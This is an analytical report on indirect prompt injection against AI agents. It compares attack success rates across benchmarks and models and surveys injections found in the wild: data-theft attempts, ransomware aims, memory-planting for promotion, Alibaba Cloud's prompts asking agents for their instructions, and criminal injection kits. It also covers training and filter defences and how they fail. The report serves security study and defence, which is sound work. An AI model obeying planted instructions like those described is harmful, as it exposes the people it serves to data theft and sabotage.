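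This is a good reason to expect a lower rate from strangers sending attacks blindly, but it is less convincing as a limit on what a determined attacker could do. The rates average over all attempts, including beginners' attempts and early drafts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Opus 4.5's 0.5% rate represents about 60 successes in 12,000 attempts, spread over a third of the scenarios. Successes also accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, so participants did not seem to be running out of attacks that worked.

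Attackers also had only one turn, so they could not follow up on the agent's response. In some real attacks they could, for example through an exchange of emails.

### Results for newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in the competition. Gray Swan and its partners have built a new benchmark with 28 further scenarios, and Anthropic used it to test Opus 5 in July 2026. The testers selected 1,130 attacks that participants had found and that worked well across different models.

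OpenAI ran a similar test on GPT-6 Astra with a larger set of 1,810 attacks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both companies estimated how often an attacker would succeed at least once within 15 tries:

| Model | Anthropic's test (1,130 attacks) | OpenAI's test (1,810 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
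| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 were tested on different sets of attacks, so the table doesn't show that Astra is four times as vulnerable. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model tested on both sets, did worse in OpenAI's test, which used the larger set, so those attacks may be harder to resist. If Astra's rate fell in the same proportion on the smaller set, it would be about 6%. This estimate is crude because it relies on a single model to convert between the tests.

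The use of safeguards outside the model also differed. Anthropic tested its own models without them and other companies' models through their public services, which may include some. If this difference favoured anyone, it was probably the other companies. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on.

OpenAI also tests indirect injection itself, using an automated attacker called GPT-Red that tries to redirect the agent. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold improvement. The improvement on Gray Swan's attacks was only about threefold. OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach to train its models, so Astra may have learned to resist that attacker in particular. Gray Swan's external test is therefore better evidence of how Astra would respond to other attackers.

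Direct injection seems easier to defend against than indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came through the chat, and failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. GPT-6 Astra still shows this pattern, with a failure rate of 0.01% when the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an assistant that mainly reads other people's documents.

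According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test the company reported. Anthropic also says there that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. It describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on Gray Swan's benchmark.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

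An attacker who can try more than once has a better chance than the rate for one try suggests. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The part in brackets is the chance that one try fails. Raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k tries fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds.

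For Opus 5, one try succeeded 0.2% of the time. Over 15 independent tries this would give 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, but Anthropic measured 2.0%. Other models show the same gap, including the older Opus 4.5, for which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark:

| Model | One try | Number of tries | If tries were independent | Measured |
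|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula overestimates the risk because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. A model that has resisted 14 attacks in one scenario is probably strong there, so the fifteenth is likely to fail too. Successful attacks tend to cluster in the scenarios where the model is weak.

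In Anthropic's test of computer use, an automated attacker from Gray Swan called Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successes came from a single scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, we would expect at least one success in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

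A similar pattern could explain the 2.0% on the main benchmark. Suppose Opus 5 had a weakness in only one of the 28 scenarios, and each try there had a 5.6% chance of success. The average over all the scenarios would be 0.2% for one try. Within 15 tries, an attacker would succeed 58% of the time in the weak scenario and never in the others, for an average of 2.1%. Many other patterns would fit about equally well, but this example shows that the 2.0% could reflect a serious risk in one kind of task and almost none in the rest, rather than a small risk everywhere.

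These averages are not much help to an organisation that uses its agent for one job. If the engineering firm's assistant mostly handles email, the firm needs to know how often attacks succeed through email, ideally against an assistant with the same tools and instructions.

The benchmark replays a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker might learn from each failure, which would make later attempts more likely to work. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also make it more likely that somebody will notice. The formula leaves out both effects, which work in opposite directions.

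### Higher rates on office work

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports much more worrying figures. PromptArmor started with GDPval, an existing benchmark of professional tasks, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. The agents had to do long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attackers' goals included stealing data, changing systems without permission and installing ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays.

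The table shows some of the 22 models on the leaderboard, with PromptArmor's 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
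| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 (DeepSeek) | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error suggest that each rate rests on roughly 200 results, so 2.4% would be about five successful attacks, too few to rank the best models precisely. The difference between GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models could easily be chance, but all three differ from Grok 4.5 by more than chance would easily explain. Rates can also vary widely between one company's models, as they do between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7, so a rate that is a few months old may be badly out of date.

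PromptArmor sells security services, so a high attack success rate is good advertising. It promotes the benchmark as having the leading attack success rate on models from every provider. This suggests that PromptArmor wanted attacks that would work, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have the opposite incentive when they test their own models. It is therefore useful that Gray Swan's benchmark and FrontierBreach produce the same result on some comparisons, for example that Opus 5 resists attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

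### Why one model gets several rates

In Anthropic's test on Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks against Opus 5 succeeded within 15 tries in 2.0% of cases. On PromptArmor's FrontierBreach, the success rate was 10.0%. The number of tries cannot explain the gap, because the attacker had fewer on FrontierBreach. PromptArmor's figures are for k = 5, which could mean either success within five tries or an average over five runs.

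The tasks are one likely reason. Long office work gives an agent more material to read and more steps at which something can go wrong. It may also look less like the material developers use to train models to resist attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded least often in programming scenarios, at 2.5%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 4.8% for tool use. They suggest a similar explanation: they built the programming scenarios from real transcripts of coding agents, which may have been closer to the models' safety training.

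Which model resists attacks better can depend on the task. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate was 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic also tested both in a web browser, using 129 environments and attacks by professional testers. Without added safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.9% against Sonnet 5. An organisation that chose Mythos 5 for browsing because of its benchmark score would have picked the more vulnerable model, at least if it added no safeguards.

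The selection of attacks affects the success rate at least as much. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 of the successful attacks and tried them on all the same models. With the unsuccessful attempts excluded, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5% in the competition to 45%, and the rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 0.5% to 2.5%.

A test designer can keep revising a test until models fail it, as OpenAI did with a simulated message board. The board was filled with messages that encouraged agents to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's instructions 52% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed OpenAI's general test of indirect injection 3.77% of the time. A model has no single true failure rate, because the rate depends on the tasks and attacks in the test.

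Added safeguards can also lower the attack success rate, but only some tests include them. Results for the model alone are most useful to developers who build their own agents, while a company that buys a finished product would want results for the whole product.

Gray Swan's competition and OpenAI's indirect test both used planted instructions, so they give little idea of how often false or misattributed data would mislead an agent. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that misattributed data could mislead agents much more often than planted instructions do.

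### What a low rate means for a busy agent

Dziemian and colleagues rightly warn that even a low attack success rate is a meaningful risk when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day. A rate of 0.2% means that, of the inputs that contain an attack, two in every thousand hijack the agent. The risk therefore also depends on how many inputs contain an attack.

If the engineering firm's assistant read 5,000 documents and messages a day, and one in 10,000 contained an attack, it would encounter an attack every other day on average, or about 183 a year.

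| Success rate per attack | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4 |
| 3.1% | 6 |
| 10% | 18 |

At a 0.2% success rate, the firm would have about a 31% chance of at least one successful attack in a year. The proportion of documents containing an attack is invented, and the expected number of successful attacks scales directly with it. If only one document in a million contained an attack, even a 10% success rate would produce only one successful attack every five or six years.

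This calculation treats every attack as average, which suits a firm that receives a random assortment of attacks much better than it suits a careful attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. Someone who tests an attack on their own copy of a product before sending it would therefore have a much higher chance of success than 0.2%.

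The same attack might then work at many organisations, as EchoLeak could have. If an attacker sent one email to 10,000 firms, it might fail at nearly all of them or succeed at thousands, even though a rate of 0.2% would suggest 20 successes. That rate is an average over many attacks, so a vendor or an insurer can't use it to tell which outcome to expect, and the outcomes are very different for them.

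Attacks can also carry over from one model to another, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 and tried them on other models, where between 44% and 81% of them worked on each model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. Choosing a resistant model therefore protects against many attacks developed on less resistant ones.

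Organisations with thousands of documents to process have a reason to choose a cheaper model, since the savings grow with the amount it reads. Anthropic designed Claude Haiku 5.5 for quick, repetitive work of this kind. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it largely matched the company's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a computer through the screen. The less capable versions of GPT-5.6 were also easier to attack, with attack success rates of 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 tries, compared with 20.0% for Sol. The engineering firm could reasonably use a cheap model to sort its own archive of drawings and pay for a more resistant one to read email from strangers.

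## Are real attackers doing this?

People do plant instructions for AI agents in live content, and several teams have counted them. Most of those found are pranks, advertising, or attempts to disrupt AI agents or keep them away. Attempts to steal data are much rarer. There seems to be no public, confirmed case of an outsider using this method to steal data from an organisation's internal knowledge system. But nearly all the counts cover only content that anyone can read, which excludes company mailboxes.

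### Google's scan of the public web

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of the English-speaking web that adds a snapshot of 2–3 billion pages each month. Software first looked for phrases typical of known injections. Most of the matches were harmless, often articles explaining prompt injection, so Google's model Gemini classified each passage by its purpose and whether it seemed out of place on the page, and people then reviewed the results.

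Most of the real injections fell into six categories:

- Pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone
- Guidance, such as asking assistants to add useful context to a summary
- Promotion of one business over others
- Deterrence of AI agents, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading
- Data theft
- Destruction, such as deleting all the files on the user's computer

Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and the example it gave was a website author's experiment. It thought the simple destructive command it examined was unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

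The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0). But Google gives no absolute numbers, and a rise from 25 cases to 33 would mean much less than a rise from 2,500 to 3,300.

The scan missed most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, and it may have missed injections with unusual wording. More importantly for an organisation, a public archive contains no private email, customer records or internal wikis. Attacks using EchoLeak or SalesBleed, flaws that researchers found in Microsoft's and Salesforce's agents, would not appear in the archive.

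### Individual cases from two security companies

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 websites with planted instructions. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten more that Forcepoint found. Grouped by their main aim, the cases look like this:

| Apparent aim | Forcepoint | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|
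| Get the agent to make a payment or donation | 2 | 4 |
| Promote a business, website or person | 2 | 3 |
| Make the agent refuse, or produce nonsense or other unwanted output | 3 | 2 |
| Destroy data or crash a computer | 1 | 2 |
| Obtain private information | 1 | 1 |
| Send the agent to an administrator's page | 1 | 0 |

At least one site, which tried to make agents send money through PayPal, appears in both lists. In a later article, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Mascellino (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites that tried to manipulate agents into paying in cryptocurrency.

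Forcepoint and Unit 42 both say that attackers are "weaponizing" the technique, but neither identifies an agent that obeyed. Some of the cases look like jokes, such as one from Forcepoint that asks for a poem about corn. The only Forcepoint case that tries to obtain private information mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking game, so it may have been part of a puzzle. Unit 42 rates severity by the author's intent rather than the chance of success, so a line in the footer of a personal website can be rated critical.

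Unit 42 also reports that the most common aims across the wider set of injections it detected were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). These percentages would fit a total of 21 about as well as a total of 2,100, so it is hard to know how much weight to give them.

The most convincing example of criminal intent is a scam page selling "military glasses", which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 injection attempts intended to make an AI system that reviews ads approve it. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad-checking system in real use.

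Sewani thinks the same wording on several sites suggests organised tools. Copying is at least as likely, because phrases like those Forcepoint searched for have circulated publicly for years. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

### Why advertising may be commoner than theft

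*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) is the largest academic count and gives the numbers that Google left out. The study searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two other search services, and confirmed 15,387 injections. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by telling them to produce garbage, and thousands more were meant to protect content or expose bots. Another 1,521 were meant to improve the reputation of a person, product or website. Only 13 were aimed at private data, and nine of those asked only for the system prompt.

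Some companies have tried to make promotion last longer by planting it in an AI assistant's memory. Over 60 days, Microsoft researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The links were often behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saved this, it could favour the company in later conversations.

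Microsoft says that every case involved a real business and none involved hackers or scammers. The researchers were counting promotional prompts, which makes this less surprising. They did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. Results varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported in Copilot.

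Planting recommendations is likely to be more common than stealing data. A company that wants assistants to recommend it needs neither access to private data nor a way to send data out, which are two of Willison's three conditions. It doesn't need to know anything about the organisations it reaches. It also gains even if only one assistant in a hundred favours it, whereas a thief usually needs a particular agent to carry out several steps. These companies put their own names in the links, so they probably see little legal risk. Free tools generate the links, and their makers advertise them as a way to grow a website's audience.

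The same openness makes promotion easier to count. An advertiser has to name the product and wants as many assistants as possible to read about it, while a thief might send one email to one firm. The ratio of 1,521 to 13 therefore probably exaggerates the difference, at least for attacks on organisations.

### Attacks on GitHub's agents

GitHub, where developers share code, is a better comparison for a company's shared store. Anyone with an account can file an "issue", such as a bug report, and many projects now have agents that read issues, sort them and sometimes run commands. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026, looking for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents.

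Researchers found 2,281 items containing hidden text for AI agents, of which only 43 were attacks. Two thirds of the items were projects' messages to their own agents. A model had labelled as attacks 1,019 of the items the researchers reviewed, but they agreed with it on only 32, so an automatic count would have been badly wrong.

The few attacks were more serious than most of those on the open web. Nineteen tried to steal secrets, such as the login tokens that let an agent change a project's code. Nine named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers must have read how those projects had set up their agents. Nineteen targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Others were more opportunistic. One account posted the same bait in 11 of its own projects, telling any agent that tried to fix the problem to follow the account and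 give its projects stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

Some of the 43 attacks may be tests by security researchers. Nakibly and Babo excluded tests that were clearly harmless but kept those that would send data to a collection service, because a real attacker could use the same service. When they replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing hidden comments before the models read the text stopped every attack.

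At a rate of one attack in 3.3 million items, the engineering firm's assistant would encounter an attack about once every 22 months if it read 5,000 items a day. The earlier example assumed one in 10,000, which meant an attack every other day. However, the GitHub figure leaves out visible instructions and plain lies, and a famous project attracts far more attacks than an obscure one. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for company email.

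### Tools for sale

Criminals are at least preparing to attack organisations' assistants. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools, sold in closed criminal forums from about $150 a month, that put instructions for AI agents into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) dates the findings to July 2026.

The calendar tool is probably the most worrying for an organisation. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings could read the planted text without any action by the user. In Proofpoint's example, the text contained instructions for the agent to upload data and then delete those instructions.

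An advertisement for a tool shows that someone expects to find customers for it, but doesn't show that the tool works. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts whether an agent would process the text in one of the PDFs. It also says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation.

### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to its customers' agents

The attacker need not be a criminal or even a stranger. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that the Chinese cloud provider had sent instructions to agents using its official command-line tool. A developer had been making ordinary queries through an agent for about an hour when some of them began to fail. Instead of the usual answers, the service returned a long block of text asking the agent for information, including:

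- The computer's login name and public internet address
- The email address attached to the developer's code
- The address of the project's code repository
- The agent's task, instructions and permitted tools

Alibaba Cloud admitted sending the prompts and said it was trying to distinguish suspected automated abuse from normal use. It blamed a high rate of requests from the developer's agent. The request rate does not fully explain what happened, because the developer later got the same response to a single request. The company promised to use such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts.

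The developer supplied none of the information. There is no sign that any other agent supplied it, but Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. One other forum user tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not.

A cloud provider has a legitimate interest in stopping abuse, but that does not justify asking a customer's agent for its instructions without the customer's knowledge. The case is also a problem for any rule that lets an agent trust official suppliers, because the developer checked the response and found that it carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain.

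### No confirmed theft from an internal store

Several sources describe real thefts, but the evidence is thin. Aviatrix, a security vendor, says attackers used malicious PDFs in September 2025 to steal customer data through the AI agents in Notion, a workplace wiki. Aviatrix doesn't name any organisation that lost data. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* describes thefts that researchers carried out as tests.

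None of the public claims seems to amount to a confirmed case. That would need evidence that planted text caused the agent to release the data, and a victim who is either identifiable or vouched for by an investigator or vendor. Some cases may not have been made public, since organisations often have legal or commercial reasons to keep a breach quiet.

### Easier routes, or thefts that nobody notices?

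Researchers have shown many times that these thefts are possible. The lack of confirmed cases may be because attackers have easier ways to get what they want. A criminal who tricks an employee into revealing a password can search the whole mailbox, while one who plants text has to get it to the agent, overcome the agent's training and get the data out. Proofpoint suspects, though it calls this speculation, that attackers have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well.

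Two recent incidents fit this explanation. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who used AI agents to break in, rather than targeting them. In March 2026 the security start-up CodeWall disclosed that it had broken into Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform. According to BeyondMachines, CodeWall got in through SQL injection. So even an attacker who wants the contents of an AI system may not need to deceive the model.

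Alternatively, thefts may be going unnoticed, since an attack like EchoLeak can leave nothing for the user to see. Even a later investigation might show only that an authorised account had opened the files. The Alibaba Cloud prompts were discovered because the developer's queries failed. If the service had answered them normally and added its questions at the end, the developer might never have looked.

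Both explanations can be partly true, and a third is that many attempts fail. But the first probably explains most of the gap for ordinary criminals. They need to make money from what they steal, often by selling it or threatening to publish it, and this tends to alert the victim. If they were often stealing through agents, there should be at least a few well-documented cases by now. Spies don't need to reveal themselves, so the lack of cases is much weaker evidence about them. It is weaker still for false answers, because an employee may take one for an ordinary mistake.

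Vendors are in the best position to provide evidence that could settle much of this, because once they know how a flaw works, they can search old logs for signs that anyone used it. Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers would be much more informative if the company had also said how far back it looked and whether its logs would have shown a successful attack.

Breach investigators could routinely check what an organisation's agents had read and done. If they did this in 500 randomly chosen breaches and found no injections, we could be 95% confident that injection played a part in fewer than about 0.6% of such breaches (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This assumes the logs were complete enough to reveal an injection.

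Researchers could also set up decoy companies with realistic mailboxes, working assistants and false secrets, and record everything that arrived. Few attacks would support the view that criminals prefer other methods. If many came and the assistants leaked the false secrets, real companies with similar assistants would probably be losing data without knowing it. Decoys would attract mass attacks more readily than spies' carefully targeted emails, so researchers would learn little about the most capable attackers.

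## How far do training and filters protect an agent?

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, and they can surround it with software that marks, inspects or blocks text. Most large vendors do both. The benefit varies widely. Added safeguards cut the attack success rate by 98% in one of Anthropic's tests and by 28% in another.

### Training the model

One kind of training teaches a model to rank instructions by source. The developer prepares examples in which lower-ranked text, such as a tool result, conflicts with higher-ranked text, such as the user's request, and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked text. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained to rank instructions, on 40 simulated workplace, travel and banking tasks. Automated attackers could revise their planted text about 250 times per task, and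 the more successful attacker hijacked the agent in 37 of the 40 tasks.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against another model, which made the test severe. They also had no version of GPT-OSS-20B without the ranking for comparison, so the ranking may have helped somewhat. But a persistent attacker could clearly overcome it.

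Developers also use adversarial training, which means training models on known attacks. They collect planted instructions that work, put them in simulated emails and web pages, and train the model to carry on with the user's task. In the simplest version, called imitation, the developer records what the agent does with clean documents and trains it to do the same when one of them contains an attack.

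Reinforcement learning lets the agent act for itself and rewards good results. In November 2025 Anthropic explained that it rewards Claude for spotting and refusing instructions planted in simulated web content. He and colleagues gave each attempt a reward of

C × (1 − H)

where C is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't, and H is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that stops work whenever a document looks suspicious therefore earns nothing.

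Without some pressure to keep completing tasks, a model can become safer partly by doing less. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, imitation training cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 40% to about 16%, with no attack present. Reinforcement learning reduced it less, to 26–30%.

### Marking text and filtering it

Marking is meant to protect an agent without changing the model. Software puts delimiters around outside text, or repeats the user's request after it, to keep the model on the user's task.

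Filters are separate programs, often small models, that can act at three points. An input filter checks a document before the agent reads it, an action filter checks each tool call before it runs, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. The link filters that failed in EchoLeak and SalesBleed were output filters.

He and colleagues compared several of these methods on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, using five fixed attacks:

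| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | 44.5% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 29.1% | 43.3% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a test model from a known task | 23.4% | 36.1% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 17.1% | 49.1% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies incoming text | 10.3% | 25.5% |
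| MELON | Runs the agent again with the user's request hidden, and looks for the same actions | 3.9% | 37.7% |
| PIGuard | Classifies incoming text | 3.3% | 33.8% |

Repeating the user's request roughly halved the attacks' success rate and also helped the agent finish its work, while adding only a little text. The input filters were more disruptive because they discard everything in a flagged document, including whatever the user needed from it. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the engineering firm's work might therefore need only to get its documents flagged.

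A filter can also be less effective against some attacks than its average suggests. PromptGuard stopped two of the five attacks completely, but another still succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 42% with no defence.

Most of these methods target planted instructions, so they would probably miss a wrong load limit on the firm's wiki. The input filter in Choi and colleagues' tests similarly missed misattributed data.

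### How Google combines the layers

Google uses several of these methods together in Workspace, its suite of office programs, where the Gemini assistant reads mail and documents. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes four kinds of defence:

- **Fixed rules** ask the user to confirm an action, clean up web addresses, and limit which tools the agent may use in combination. Google can change them through simple settings, so they are the quickest response to a new attack.
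- **Classifiers** detect attacks, and Google retrains them on new examples.
- **Checks by a language model** follow written instructions, which Google revises.
- **The Gemini model** has its own training to ignore commands in data.

If a stranger emailed the engineering firm's assistant an instruction to forward a contract, the attack would succeed only if all three defences failed. A classifier might flag the email, Gemini might not follow the instruction, or a rule might require the manager to approve the outgoing message.

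Google looks for new attacks through its own testers, automated tools, rewards for outside researchers, and public reports. It reproduces each one, records it in a catalogue, and uses a system called Simula to generate variants. It uses some variants for training and others for testing. Google then simulates attacks on programs such as Gmail and Docs with and without a given defence, which is a sound way to measure what that defence adds.

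The test examples are limited to variants of attacks Google already knows. A good score shows that a defence can recognise a new version of an old attack, but it is much weaker evidence that the defence can recognise a new kind of attack. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no rates, so a customer can't tell how much protection each layer provides.

### Results with and without safeguards

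Anthropic does publish rates. Its main safeguard is a set of probes, which are small detectors that use the model's internal activity to flag suspicious tool results before the model acts on them. Some products also offer "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

The table combines results from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Opus 5 (July 2026). Both models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before acting. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

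| Model and setting | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Broken scenarios, without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% → 0.5% | 81 → 5 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5, browser (auto mode) | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
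| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |

For the browser test of Opus 4.8, Anthropic had professional testers develop attacks against Opus 4.7. It tried those attacks on Opus 4.8, with ten attempts in each environment, and counted only planted text that the model viewed. The coding and computer-use tests used the automated attacker Shade, with 200 attempts per scenario. In the coding test, Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models.

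The safeguards may have done so much better in the browser partly because the browser attacks came from work on another model, while Shade could refine its attacks as it went. With 200 tries, Shade succeeded in more than a third of the coding scenarios against Opus 4.8, even with safeguards on.

Extended thinking had no consistent effect either. When Opus 4.8 had no safeguards, turning thinking off reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser but raised it from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding.

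Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was easier to attack than Opus 4.7 in coding and computer use. Anthropic says that safeguards make it about as hard to attack as the older model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions this and calls the safeguards a "deployment-level patch". The figures support the critique's doubt in two of the three settings. With safeguards on both models, Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding (2.09% against 0.43%) and much worse in computer use (5.11% against 0.61%), but better in the browser (0.5% against 4.2%).

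The fact that the protection is a patch matters much more to a company that builds its own agent than to someone who uses the finished product. VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% figure applies to Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and Cowork products, and that developers who connect to the model directly don't get those safeguards. If the engineering firm built its assistant that way, the 31.5% would be the more relevant browser figure, unless the firm added its own filters.

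### What the zero means

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser environments, mostly because of auto mode. With auto mode on, Anthropic also recorded only one successful attack against Opus 4.8 and none against Mythos 5, although nearly 30% of attempts succeeded against each of those models without safeguards.

The test also cannot rule out rare failures. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of environments like these, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in 20 (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). The attacks also seem to be the ones testers developed against Opus 4.7, since the two system cards give identical rates for Opus 4.8 without safeguards. The lack of successes is therefore weaker evidence about an attacker who has time to study auto mode itself.

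Opus 5 did worse in coding. With probes on, 0.18% of Shade's attempts succeeded, but those successes broke four of the 40 scenarios.

### Why a larger collection of attacks may not help

Adversarial training needs many attacks, so developers use automated tools to write them. He et al., from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, tested whether the tool that finds the most attacks also provides the best training.

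They ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, and tested both copies on the same 40 difficult tasks as GPT-OSS-20B. Each copy faced three attacks that were not in its training, and the table gives the worst of the three results:

| Tool | Practice tasks broken | Working attacks collected | Test tasks hijacked after training |
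|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

Training on the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence. The researchers think this is because the variety of attacks matters more than the number. A tool that generates attacks can keep earning rewards by rewording one successful trick, so the model trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks and remains vulnerable to others.

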